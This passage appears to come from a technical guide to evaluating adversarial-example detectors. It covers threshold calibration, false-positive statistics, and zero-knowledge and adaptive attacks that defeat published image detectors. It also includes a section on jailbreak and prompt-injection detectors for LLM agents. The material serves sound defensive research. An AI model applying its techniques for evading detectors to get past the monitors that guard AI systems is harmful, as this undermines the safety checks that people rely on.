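Step 3 works because the score of a new clean image from the same source is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions among the sorted scores. The chance that it lands above τ is therefore k/(n + 1), which is at most α. With 9,999 images and a target of 1%, τ is the 100th-highest score. A target of 0.1% needs at least 999 images, because k would be 0 with fewer.

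The images in the second part should not come from the classifier's training data. Networks tend to be more confident on their training images, so a threshold based on those images may reject too many new ones. The evaluator should also state whether the clean images include ones the classifier mislabels, since detectors are often more likely to reject these.

A threshold set using adversarial examples depends on the attack that generated them and on the assumed mix of clean and adversarial inputs. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an experiment with 6,000 clean and 6,000 adversarial images, where the researchers chose the threshold with the highest accuracy on the training portion. This choice assumes that half of all inputs are attacks and that rejecting a clean image is as serious as missing an attack.

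Maximizing accuracy may not determine a single false-positive rate. For Flach's twenty scores, thresholds of 0.65 and 0.55 both give the highest possible accuracy, 75%, but the first rejects 10% of clean inputs and the second 20%.

Adversarial examples can also influence the result through settings other than the threshold. Bhusal and colleagues set their thresholds on clean images, but they chose how much random noise their detector adds to each image by finding the amount that worked best against attacks on a validation set. An evaluator who does this should test the detector on attacks that were not used to choose the noise level.

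### Measuring the rate that results

The realised false-positive rate, measured in step 4, will rarely equal the target exactly, as Bhusal and colleagues note. They plot the realised rates against the targets.

The measurement itself has a margin of error. If a detector rejects x of n clean test images, the measured rate is f̂ = x/n, and a 95% Wilson interval for the true rate is

(f̂ + z²/2n ± z√(f̂(1 − f̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

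For 10 false positives in 1,000 images, the confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The detector might therefore reject between 5,000 and 18,000 of every million clean inputs.

| Clean test images | False positives | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
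| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1% | 0.94% to 1.06% |

If a detector produces no false positives on n clean images, the 95% upper limit on its false-positive rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 images, that limit is 0.3%, which would still mean 3,000 false positives in a million clean inputs.

Sampling error affects the threshold too. SAEgis sets its threshold using only 100 clean images. If the threshold is the third-highest score, so that two images score above it, the expected false-positive rate on new images is 3/101, or about 3%, and the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.6% and 7.0%. The SAEgis paper states that its procedure keeps the false-positive rate at or below the target, but this is certain only for the 100 images used to set the threshold.

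The formula assumes independent images. A thousand frames from ten videos contain much less information than a thousand separate photographs. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole videos instead of individual frames.

A report of the result could read:

> We set the threshold on 9,999 clean images for a target false-positive rate of 1%. On 10,000 other clean images from the same source, the detector rejected 104, a rate of 1.04% (95% interval 0.86% to 1.26%). We used no adversarial examples to choose the threshold or any other setting.

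### When the clean inputs change

All these calculations assume that clean inputs in deployment resemble those used to set the threshold. Some of the SAEgis experiments violate this assumption by setting thresholds on medical images and then testing the detectors on two collections of ordinary photographs, NIPS17 and LLaVA.

The SAEgis paper gives precision and detection rates. A reader can use them to calculate the number of false positives, which is the number of detected attacks × (1 − precision) / precision. The figures below are for M-Attack, one of the three attacks tested. SAEgis counts active internal features associated with attacks. The comparison detector checks whether the model's internal response to an image is closer to its average response to clean images or to adversarial images.

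| Clean images rejected out of 100, with a 2% target set on medical images | Medical | NIPS17 | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison detector, one layer | 2 | 97 | 100 |
| SAEgis, one layer | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| SAEgis, three layers | 5 | 19 | 10 |

The comparison detector also caught every attack on both photograph collections, as would be expected of a detector that rejects nearly everything. SAEgis rejected many fewer clean images, but with three layers it still rejected 19 of the 100 clean NIPS17 images, far more than sampling error would explain.

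Scores can also shift the other way. With a threshold set on LLaVA photographs, one-layer SAEgis rejected one of 100 clean medical images but caught only 66% of the M-Attack examples. With a threshold set on medical images, it caught 79%.

### The same arithmetic for hostile text

Three studies from October and November 2026 measure these problems in detectors of hostile text. The inputs are prompts or records of an AI agent's actions instead of images, but thresholds and false-positive rates work the same way. None of the attacks adapts to the detector.

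Tehabsim and colleagues set jailbreak detectors to a 5% false-positive rate using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then measured the rate on 500 prompts written by real users. The MTK detector's false-positive rate on these prompts ranged from 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the language model. Because the threshold was set using only 200 prompts, chance could explain rates up to about 9%.

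They also set new thresholds on other prompts from real users. The detection rates below are averages over twelve jailbreak families at these new thresholds.

| Language model | Realised rate, threshold from curated prompts | Realised rate, threshold from real prompts | Detected at 5% target | Detected at 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
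| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

With the curated threshold, MTK had caught 96.5% of the attacks on Llama-2, but much of its apparent strength came from a threshold that also rejected nearly a quarter of harmless prompts. One likely cause of these false positives is that MTK compares each prompt with stored examples, some from Dolly. Other Dolly prompts therefore look unusually harmless, and the threshold ends up too low. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the difference, because thresholds set on equally few real prompts gave lower false-positive rates.

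*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) studied detectors that read the record of an agent's actions and flag sessions in which planted instructions have taken over the agent. It reviewed eleven earlier evaluations. In the test sets that mixed normal sessions with attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

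One of their own detectors has an AUC of 0.879. At its chosen threshold, it catches 77.1% of attacks and flags 19.2% of harmless sessions. If 2% of sessions are attacks, its precision is 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for each correct one. If 0.1% are attacks, its precision falls to 0.4%.

Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the test includes. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of deliberately difficult ones. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only difficult ones. Reports of a false-positive rate should therefore describe the clean data used to measure it.

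Abbasi and colleagues chose their thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. Even on test data from the same source, one of their detectors caught only 68.2% of attacks. Fixing the detection rate on known attacks left both the false-positive rate and the rate of missed attacks uncertain.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors that look for instructions hidden in the emails, records and web pages that agents read. At their default thresholds, false-positive rates on harmless outputs from agents' tools ranged from 0% to over 90%. False-positive rates on ordinary writing did not reliably predict those on tool outputs. For example, ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% of tool outputs in one set of simulated tasks and 66.9% in another.

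An agent may read several outputs during one task, and a single false alarm can stop the task. In the first set, which had about 3.5 outputs per task, a detector that flagged 3.5% of harmless outputs would have stopped 12.4% of tasks, close to the roughly 12% that the formula for repeated rejections gives.

Liu also compared detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on a benchmark that resembled its training data but 2.1% in the first set of agent tasks. Even the lower figure is somewhat generous, because Liu set the threshold on the same 585 harmless outputs used to measure the false-positive rate.

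## The first test: attacks made without knowledge of the detector

Once the threshold is fixed on clean images, the evaluator can start attacking, beginning with the zero-knowledge test, which targets only the classifier.

### Running the test

1. Choose clean test images that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Attack the bare classifier with a strong iterative method, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack or PGD with many steps and several starting points. The attack code must not use the detector at all, even to choose between two finished images.
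3. Check that the attack fools the classifier on nearly every image. An undefended network should offer little resistance, so a low success rate usually means that the attack needs better settings.
4. Run the detector on the attacked images without changing the threshold.
5. Report the false-positive rate, the detection rate over the images that fooled the classifier, and the joint success rate.

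Suppose the attack fools the classifier on all 1,000 images and the detector, at a 1% false-positive rate, rejects 700. The joint success rate is 30%, and the evaluator can stop there. If the detector rejects 990 images instead, the evaluator has learned only that this attack leaves traces the detector detects, which a better-informed attacker might be able to remove.

Carlini and Wagner set no passing threshold for this test. Evaluators should choose a maximum joint success rate before running the attack, because it is easy to justify accepting 75% detection afterwards.

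### The results from 2017

Early papers on detectors reported strong results. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to an inner layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier. On equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the detector was over 80% accurate for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate for those that cut it below 10%.

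Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, proposed two detection methods. One retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples, and it detected over 80% of them on two of three datasets. The other statistically tests whether a batch of inputs comes from the same source as the training data, and it could flag batches of 50 adversarial examples.

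Li and Li (2016), in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*, examined the inner layers of ImageNet classifiers one after another. Using only the first layer, their detector accepted over 80% of clean images and no adversarial ones.

Carlini and Wagner ran the zero-knowledge test on nine of their ten detectors. The tenth discards the less important PCA patterns before classification, and they attacked it only with full knowledge of the detector. An asterisk in the table marks their own reproduction of a detector's performance against fast gradient sign or JSMA.

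| Detector | Earlier result | Carlini-Wagner attack, MNIST | Carlini-Wagner attack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | Over 80% detected on two of three datasets | 98.5% detected | 70% detected at 40% FPR |
| Separate network that examines the image | Nearly 100% accurate* | 98% accurate | 70% detected at 40% FPR |
| Network attached to an inner layer | 99% detected* | Not tested | 81% detected at 28% FPR |
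| PCA of the image | Adversarial images give more weight to the last patterns | Attacks detected | No detectable difference |
| PCA of inner layers, first layer | 80% detected at 0% FPR, as Carlini and Wagner restate it | 62% detected at 37% FPR | 56% detected at 40% FPR |
| Statistical test on batches | Flags batches of 50 | Misses batches of 100 | Misses a batch of 10,000 |
| Kernel density | Designers argued that adversarial examples follow a different distribution | Attacks detected | Adversarial image looks more natural than the original 80% of the time |
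| Dropout uncertainty | 96% detected at under 1% FPR on MNIST* | 75% detected | 95% detected |
| Blurring | Right label among the top five for 73% of attacked ImageNet images, up from almost 0% | 80% of low-confidence attacks no longer work | Not reported |

Carlini and Wagner judged six of the ten detectors significantly less effective than people had believed, even against this unaware attacker. The papers that introduced the first two detectors in the table, however, never claimed that those detectors worked on CIFAR-10.

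The 99% figure for Metzen and colleagues' detector also did not come from its designers, who claimed over 90% accuracy on the most damaging attacks. Carlini and Wagner's version caught 81% of attacks and rejected 28% of clean images, which amounts to 76.5% accuracy on a balanced test set. Some of the gap may come from the reproduction, since they found this detector very hard to train and reported the best version they managed. They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the designers had not released their code.

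Their account of Li and Li's detector differs from the original in two ways. In the original, 80% is the share of clean images that the first layer clears. If adversarial examples count as the positives, that layer detects 100% of them at a false-positive rate of just under 20%. Later layers then clear more of the clean images.

Carlini and Wagner also reported that the full detector rejects 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10. They assumed it rejects an image as soon as one layer flags it, but Li and Li describe a detector that accepts an image as soon as one layer clears it. Under that rule, extra layers reduce both the detection rate and the false-positive rate. If a second layer had the same rates as the first on MNIST and made independent errors, the two together would catch 38% of attacks at a 14% false-positive rate, so the detector fails under this rule too.

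The kernel density detector rejects an image if the classifier's internal response to it is far from the responses to training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image was usually closer than the clean image it came from, so no rejection threshold could give useful protection.

Dropout uncertainty, which switches off random parts of the network, did best overall. Its detection rates of 75% and 95% justify harder tests, but they are limited evidence that the detector works. Carlini and Wagner give no false-positive rate with either figure, and on MNIST the detector missed a quarter of the attacks even though the attacker was unaware of it.

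### Weak attacks

Many of the original evaluations relied on weak attacks such as fast gradient sign and JSMA. Switching to the Carlini-Wagner attack cut the dropout detector's detection rate on MNIST from 96% to 75%. Carlini and Wagner accept fast gradient sign and JSMA as a first check but not as the whole evaluation. They point out that fast gradient sign was designed to demonstrate that neural networks are highly linear, not to produce high-quality attacks. Grosse and colleagues, who had used both attacks, later added a footnote acknowledging that their approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks.

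A large perturbation budget can make a detector look better than it is in the same way. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu et al., 2025) tested its detector on images altered to make a vision-language model answer harmful requests. The detector's accuracy was 86.8% at an L∞ budget of 16/255, 94.8% at 64/255 and 98.2% with no limit. A larger budget cannot hurt an attacker who chooses how much of it to use, but PGD tends to use most of it. An evaluator should therefore also run the attack at several smaller budgets, and run the Carlini-Wagner attack at several settings of κ. In Carlini and Wagner's test of blurring, for example, high-confidence attacks could still work after the blur, but only with about three times the distortion.

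Detectors can also rank differently under different strong attacks, as they did under Granese and colleagues' attack objectives. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) compared its own method with several older detectors on CIFAR-10. The results for two of the older detectors follow.

| Attack | Mahalanobis detector, accuracy | Feature squeezing, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
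| PGD | 91.3% | 74.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 73.6% | 86.0% |
| AutoAttack | 68.9% | 82.7% |

The Mahalanobis detector would be 17 points ahead in a study that used only PGD and 12 points behind in one that used only the Carlini-Wagner attack.

### Training and testing on the same attack

Another weakness of the 98.5% detection rate for the extra-class method is that Carlini and Wagner trained the detector on examples from the Carlini-Wagner attack, then tested it on new examples from the same attack. The result shows that a network can learn to recognise an attack it has already seen.

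Metzen and colleagues measured how well such learning carries over to other attacks. They trained a separate detector on each of five attacks, using ten ImageNet classes, and tested every detector on all five. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. The iterative attacks below repeat small gradient steps, as PGD does. DeepFool repeatedly estimates where the nearest boundary between two labels lies and moves the image towards it.

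| Tested on | Trained on fast gradient sign | Trained on iterative L2 | Trained on DeepFool L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 89% | 63% | 84% |
| Iterative L∞ | 84% | 61% | 81% |
| Iterative L2 | 66% | 90% | 88% |
| DeepFool L2 | 61% | 78% | 85% |
| DeepFool L∞ | 80% | 69% | 83% |

The detector trained on the fast gradient sign attack scored 89% on that attack but only 61% on one version of DeepFool. The detector trained on that version of DeepFool scored at least 81% on every attack tested. In general, detectors trained on stronger attacks did better on weaker ones than detectors trained on weaker attacks did on stronger ones.

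The size of the perturbation also matters. Detectors trained on small perturbations usually caught larger ones, but those trained on large perturbations often missed smaller ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the same problem in a similar detector. In an odd exception from the ImageNet experiments, a detector trained on the smallest iterative L2 attack did no better than guessing on that attack, while one trained with a perturbation budget three times as large recognised it with 78% accuracy. The first detector had evidently failed to learn a detectable pattern.

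An unfamiliar attack can also be easier to detect than the one used in training. Li and Li trained their detector on L-BFGS, an early attack that uses optimisation to find a small change to an image, and tested it on images produced by simulated evolution. With AlexNet as the classifier, the detector's accuracy was 83.4% on the L-BFGS attack and 97.3% on the evolved images. The evolved images look nothing like photographs, and Li and Li attribute the high accuracy to this. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the detector would handle an unfamiliar attack that makes faint changes to a real photograph.

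Training on a mixture of attacks and then testing on each one separately doesn't solve the problem, because the detector has still seen every attack. *NeuroTrace* uses this design but calls the result "multi-attack robustness" and avoids the term "attack-agnostic". It tests transfer separately by training the detector only on attacks that use the classifier's internals and testing it on attacks that don't, then swapping the two groups. If only a few attacks are available, an evaluator can leave out one at a time, train on the rest and report the result for the one left out. The evaluator should also choose the threshold, features and layers without using the attack left out.

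### The border pixels of MNIST

A detector can also succeed because of a peculiarity of the dataset. One of the PCA detectors rejects images that give unusual weight to the last of PCA's 784 patterns. It detected the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, and Carlini and Wagner worked out why:

1. The makers of MNIST placed each digit in the centre of a larger grid, so the pixels near the edge are almost always exactly 0.
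2. PCA puts the patterns along which the training images vary most first and those along which they vary least last. Border pixels hardly vary, so the last patterns consist mainly of border pixels. The last 74 patterns account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training images.
3. A clean digit therefore has weights of almost zero on those patterns.
4. The attack can change any pixel, and it typically leaves some border pixels slightly above 0.
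5. These small changes give the adversarial image much larger weights on the last patterns, and the detector rejects it.

A program that only checked whether the border was black would probably have done about as well. On CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. Even on MNIST, an attacker who knew about the detector could leave the border unchanged.

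Li and Li had noticed a similar signal in an inner layer of an ImageNet classifier. Some adversarial images had extreme weights on the last PCA patterns, and a detector based on these weights was over 99% accurate. They abandoned it because those patterns barely affect the classifier's answer, so an attacker could remove the signal and still fool the classifier.

The simplest protection against such artefacts is to test on a second, very different dataset. An evaluator can also repeat the attack while allowing changes only to pixels that vary among clean images. If the detection rate then falls sharply, the detector was relying on changes to the pixels that stay constant. File formats can also create artefacts. Clean images from 8-bit files have only 256 possible values per colour channel, but an attack may produce values in between, so the evaluator should round the attacked images to those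 256 values before scoring them.

### Unfamiliar attacks and datasets since 2025

Recent detectors still tend to do worse on attacks absent from their training, although some now lose only a few percentage points. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, built a detector for models that match images with text. The detector compares each image with a fixed list of general descriptions, then gives a small network 43 measurements of the model's response. They trained that network either on the attack used in the test or on PGD alone. These are the AUCs for one of the three models on CIFAR-10.

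| Test attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained on PGD only |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 99.6% | 90.4% |
| MI-FGSM, a gradient-sign attack with momentum | 98.6% | 95.1% |
| Flow, which warps the image | 99.9% | 96.6% |
| AutoAttack | 99.0% | 97.8% |

Across three datasets and three models, training on PGD alone lowered the AUC in 35 of 36 comparisons. The small loss on AutoAttack is unsurprising because AutoAttack includes variants of PGD.

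The drop in AUC from 99.6% to 90.4% is more serious than it looks. An AUC of 99.6% guarantees a detection rate of at least about 92% at a 5% false-positive rate, but with an AUC of 90.4% the detection rate could be zero. If the scores were bell-shaped, the detection rate would fall from about 98% to 58%.

Yang and colleagues' detector calculates 51 properties of the image itself, such as how much fine detail it contains, and gives them to a small classifier. One version, trained on the Carlini-Wagner attack, was 99.5% accurate on that attack but 86.2% accurate on DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of adversarial ImageNet images. Its AUC on DAmageNet was still 99.2%, so its scores separated clean and adversarial images well, and much of the loss in accuracy came from the threshold. A threshold set on clean images to give a 5% false-positive rate would have caught at least 84% of the adversarial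 images.

One of the older detectors in the same study groups images by which units in the network they activate. It was 98% to 99% accurate on familiar attacks, but its accuracy and AUC both averaged only 84% to 86% on unfamiliar ones. Because AUC does not depend on the threshold, choosing a better threshold would not have fixed this.

The largest drops come from the SAEgis experiments on models that answer questions about pictures. The detectors were trained on either M-Attack or SSA-CWA, an older and weaker attack, then tested against M-Attack on the NIPS17 photographs at a target false-positive rate of 2%. PIP, an earlier detector, works by giving the model an irrelevant question and checking which parts of the input the model attends to.

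| Share of M-Attack examples detected | Trained on M-Attack | Trained on SSA-CWA |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison detector, one layer | 87% | 4% |
| SAEgis, one layer | 95% | 35% |
| PIP | 87% | 71% |
| Comparison detector, three layers | 100% | 100% |
| SAEgis, three layers | 100% | 99% |

Combining three layers seems to close the gap, but the test's designers chose those layers from nine candidates in trials with FOA-Attack, whose perturbations closely resemble those of M-Attack. M-Attack was therefore not entirely new to them. It would be fairer to choose the layers using SSA-CWA alone, or to also test on an attack that played no part in the design.

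Changing the training dataset can hurt detection even when the attack stays the same. PIP caught 96% of M-Attack examples on the LLaVA photographs when trained on the same collection, but only 34% when trained on medical images. Its precision implies that it rejected about two of the 100 clean photographs in each case, so the drop in detection did not show up in its false-positive rate.

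## The second test: attacks aimed at the detector

A detector that passes the zero-knowledge test next faces a perfect-knowledge attacker, who looks for images that the classifier mislabels and the detector fails to flag. Researchers use the term "adaptive attack" for an attack designed against a particular defence.

### What a fair test needs

1. Fix the classifier, detector, threshold and perturbation budget before designing the attack.
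2. Write an objective that rewards a wrong label and a low detector score on the same image.
3. Search within the budget from several starting points, and keep the best image found.
4. Run the finished images through the complete system, including any preprocessing and randomness.
5. Count an image as a success only if it stays within the budget, gets a wrong label and gets past the detector.

Step 4 matters because some detectors contain operations, such as rounding or counting, that provide no useful gradient. The attacker may replace such an operation with a smooth approximation during the search, but the resulting images have to fool the original detector. For step 5, Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked every adversarial example they kept and found none outside the budget.

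### How an attack can waste its budget

Most adaptive attacks minimise a weighted sum,

L(x′) + λ · D(x′),

where L is small when the classifier gives the wrong label that the attacker wants, D is the detector score, and λ sets how much the score counts. A poor choice of λ can make a weak detector look strong.

Suppose an attacker can make ten units of change to an image, and that six units aimed at the classifier are enough to fool it and three aimed at the detector are enough to get past it. A successful attack therefore exists. But if each loss term falls linearly, the weighted sum is smallest when all ten units go to whichever weighted term falls faster. With a high λ, that is the detector term, and the attack produces an accepted image with the right label; with a low λ, it produces a wrongly labelled image that the detector rejects. The success rate is zero either way, and an evaluator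 could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector is robust.

Real losses are curved, so some value of λ often works, but the evaluator has to find it. Bryniarski and colleagues call the problem perturbation waste. They add that a λ suited to the end of a search may not suit its start, in which case no fixed value will work.

They proposed two attacks that need no λ. One of them, selective gradient descent, checks how the classifier labels the image before each step. If the image doesn't yet have the target label, the step tries to fool the classifier; otherwise it tries to fool the detector. In the example, the attack would use six units on the classifier and then three on the detector.

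Orthogonal gradient descent makes the same choice, but also removes the part of each step that would affect the other goal. If u is the gradient it is following and v is the gradient for the other goal, it moves along

u − (u·v / ‖v‖²) v.

This helps when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, because ordinary steps would then keep undoing each other.

To check whether an attack wastes effort, an evaluator can record the label and detector score of every failed image. If many failures have the right label and a score far below the threshold, the attack is putting too much effort into evading the detector. If many have a confident wrong label and a score just above the threshold, it is putting too little effort into evading the detector.

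### The results from 2017

Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to each detector's design. The simplest case was the detector from Grosse and colleagues, who retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial examples. If the retrained network gives an image the attacker's target label, it has not labeled the image "adversarial", so an ordinary attack on that network both causes the misclassification and evades detection. The attack succeeded every time on MNIST, and the mean L2 distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

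For a detector that is a separate network, they joined the two networks into one by giving the classifier an extra output:

(Z_D + 1) × the largest of the classifier's own outputs.

Z_D is the detector's raw output, which is positive when the detector rejects the image. A positive Z_D makes the extra output the largest, so the combined network gives an ordinary label only to images that the detector accepts. The combined network was then attacked as if it were a single classifier.

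| Detector | Dataset | Mean L2 distortion, classifier alone | Mean L2 distortion, with detector | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class for adversarial examples | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 | 10% |
| Separate network that examines the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 | 13% |
| Network attached to an inner layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 | 34% |
| Dropout uncertainty | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 | 80% |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 | 86% |

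These attacks had no fixed limit on distortion and searched for the nearest image that worked. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack without a limit should always succeed eventually, so evaluators should compare the distortion needed. An increase of 10% in that distortion is hardly any protection. The last two detectors, however, made attacks on MNIST noticeably harder, and people can begin to see the changes at a distortion of 3.81. With a limit of 3, an evaluator would probably have found that both detectors stopped many attacks.

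Carlini and Wagner attacked the kernel density detector in two phases. They first made an ordinary adversarial example, which the detector usually caught. Starting from that image, they searched for one that kept the wrong label and that the detector scored as more typical than half of the training images. To save time, they compared each candidate with only 100 randomly chosen training images.

Blurring was easier to defeat. A blur is a fixed calculation on neighbouring pixels, so the attackers treated it as an extra first layer of the network and attacked the combined network, with no increase in mean distortion.

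Discarding the less important PCA patterns made simple networks harder to attack, but this defence seemed effective only because it was compared with a weak classifier. Carlini and Wagner trained 26 networks that ignore how pixels are arranged, keeping between 9 and 784 patterns. Fooling the one that kept 25 took nearly three times as much distortion as fooling the one that kept all 784. An ordinary convolutional network, the standard type for images, was harder to fool than any of them, even with no defence, and was more accurate. The same attacks also defeated the detector that looks for unusual weights on the last patterns, because the attacks changed only the first ones.

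### The dropout detector

The dropout detector, which runs the classifier 30 times with random parts switched off, had done best in the zero-knowledge test.

Carlini and Wagner first reused the method that had worked on the separate detector network. They gave the classifier an extra output that was largest whenever the uncertainty exceeded the threshold, then attacked the combined model. The detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

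The attack rarely found a successful image because its objective combined terms on very different scales. The detector calculates uncertainty from the classifier's probabilities, which can vary by several orders of magnitude, while the raw outputs in the rest of the objective usually vary by only one. No value of the Carlini-Wagner attack's constant c could balance the terms.

They then left uncertainty out of the objective, because an image that gets the same label no matter which parts of the network are off will have low uncertainty anyway. They fixed a set of random versions of the network and searched for an image that all of them gave the target label. With enough versions, the image will probably get the same label under new random draws too. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

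The detector still raised the mean distortion on CIFAR-10 about fivefold, to 1.1, although people could not see the changes. Carlini and Wagner considered it the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken.

Both attacks used perfect knowledge. If Carlini and Wagner had stopped after the first, they could have truthfully reported that the detector caught 60% of attacks by someone who knew everything about it.

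*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector whose final score would mislead an attack in a different way. The score combines two measurements. One is how badly the network's last internal response predicts its earlier ones. The other is how much the network's output changes, relative to its internal responses, when the image is slightly transformed. The detector ranks each measurement against those of clean images, converts the rank into a position on a bell curve, then adds the squares of the two positions.

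A rank changes only when the measurement passes that of another clean image, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack that follows the gradient of the final score therefore gets no guidance from the detector. The attacker needs to use the gradients of the two underlying measurements, or of a smooth version of the ranking. Pushing both measurements as low as possible would also fail, because squaring makes unusually low values as suspicious as unusually high ones. The attack should instead aim for the middle of the clean range. Yun and colleagues include adaptive attacks in their evaluation and examine the gradients of the adaptive objective, which is a sensible check for this kind of score.

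### Four detectors broken in 2021

Bryniarski and colleagues tested their attacks on four detectors that nobody had yet broken:

- Honeypot trains the classifier to respond strongly to planted patterns. Attacks tend to drift towards these patterns, and the detector rejects images that produce a similar internal response.
- Dense layer analysis (DLA) uses a second network to examine the classifier's internal responses.
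- The sensitivity inconsistency detector (SID) compares the classifier with a second one that transforms the image first, and rejects images on which their outputs differ too much.
- The steganalysis detector borrows a technique for finding messages hidden in pictures. It looks for unusual relationships between neighbouring pixels.

The table gives the success rates of targeted attacks with ε = 0.01, about 2.6/255. SR@5 and SR@50 are the percentages of attacks that fool both the classifier and the detector when the detector's false-positive rate is 5% and 50%, respectively.

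| Detector | Attack success claimed by its designers | SR@5 | SR@50 | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot, CIFAR-10 | 2% | 100% | 93% | Orthogonal |
| DLA, CIFAR-10 | At most 13% | 83% | 44% | Selective |
| SID, CIFAR-10 | At most 9% | 93% | 77% | Orthogonal |
| Steganalysis, ImageNet | 3% | 99% | 54% | Orthogonal, the only one tried |

With a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255, SR@5 was 100% for all four. Honeypot failed badly even at a false-positive rate that no one could use in practice: with half of all clean images rejected, 93% of attacks still worked. (The text of the paper puts this above 99.9%, but the results table has 93%.)

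The choice between the two attacks mattered most for DLA. At the smaller budget, orthogonal gradient descent succeeded on only 37% of images, compared with 83% for the selective version. Testing with only the orthogonal attack would have missed more than half of the successes. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method to new detectors without thinking about how each one works.

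For Honeypot, DLA and SID, the evaluators used the designers' own code or trained models. They also sent the images from successful attacks to the designers of Honeypot and DLA, who confirmed that they worked. This check is useful when an evaluator has converted a system from one software library to another, as happened with Honeypot.

The steganalysis result is less direct because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt the detector. The original passed pixel statistics to a group of simple classifiers that are difficult to attack with gradient-based methods. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced this group with a small neural network and tested only the simpler of the detector's two sets of statistics. Their result is good evidence that those statistics don't reliably reveal adversarial examples, but weaker evidence about the published detector.

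The statistics are based on counts of how often particular pixel differences occur, so the attack used a smooth approximation of the counts to obtain gradients. It could make altered images score about the same as clean ones but had trouble pushing their scores any lower. The SR@50 was 54% because a threshold that rejects half of the clean images also rejects about half of the altered images that score like them.

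### Signs that the attack has failed

When an adaptive attack finds few successful images, the evaluator has to determine whether the detector stopped it or the attack was weak. Carlini and colleagues list several warning signs of a weak attack, most of which apply to detectors with little change.

- **A larger budget doesn't help.** Every image allowed by a small budget is also allowed by a larger one, so the success rate should never fall as ε grows. With no limit at all, the attacker can replace the image with a clean picture of something else that the detector accepts, so success should reach 100%.
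- **More steps still help.** If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the search had not finished. On CIFAR-10 or ImageNet with a budget of 8/255, gradient attacks usually settle within 100 to 1,000 steps, but some defences have needed a million.
- **A single large step beats many small ones.** Fast gradient sign should not outperform PGD.
- **Attacks without gradients do better.** If trial and error, random noise or images made for another model succeed where the gradient attack fails, the detector is probably hiding useful gradients. For random noise, Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 tries per image.
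- **The unaware attack does better.** Extra knowledge should never lower the success rate.

Evaluators should make these comparisons image by image, because a gradient attack can match random noise on average yet fail on every image where the noise succeeds.

Gradient-free attacks tend to fail on random systems anyway, so they are a poor check on detectors that use randomness. The evaluator can instead fix the random draws and attack again. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably faulty. Once it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

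Evaluators can also check a new attack by trying it on a detector that others have already broken, or on one built to be weak. An attack that fails on these would probably fail on any detector. Carlini and colleagues stress that passing all these checks does not prove that an evaluation is sound, since a completely ineffective defence could pass them too.

Sometimes an attack performs poorly because of the software that implements it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise a comparison of 102 attacks on classifiers. They rate each attack by how close it comes, across all perturbation budgets, to the best results from all the attacks combined, with 100% meaning that it matches them. On CIFAR-10, the AdvLib library's version of APGD scored 90.9%, while the ART library's version scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps largely to small differences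 in the code, such as the number of restarts or the loss function.

Their benchmark also records the best altered image found at any point in the search, whereas many libraries return the last one. This could matter even more for detectors, because an attack that alternates between two goals may find an image that meets both and then move away from it.

### Adaptive tests since 2025

Recent papers on detectors often include adaptive attacks, but the quality of these tests varies.

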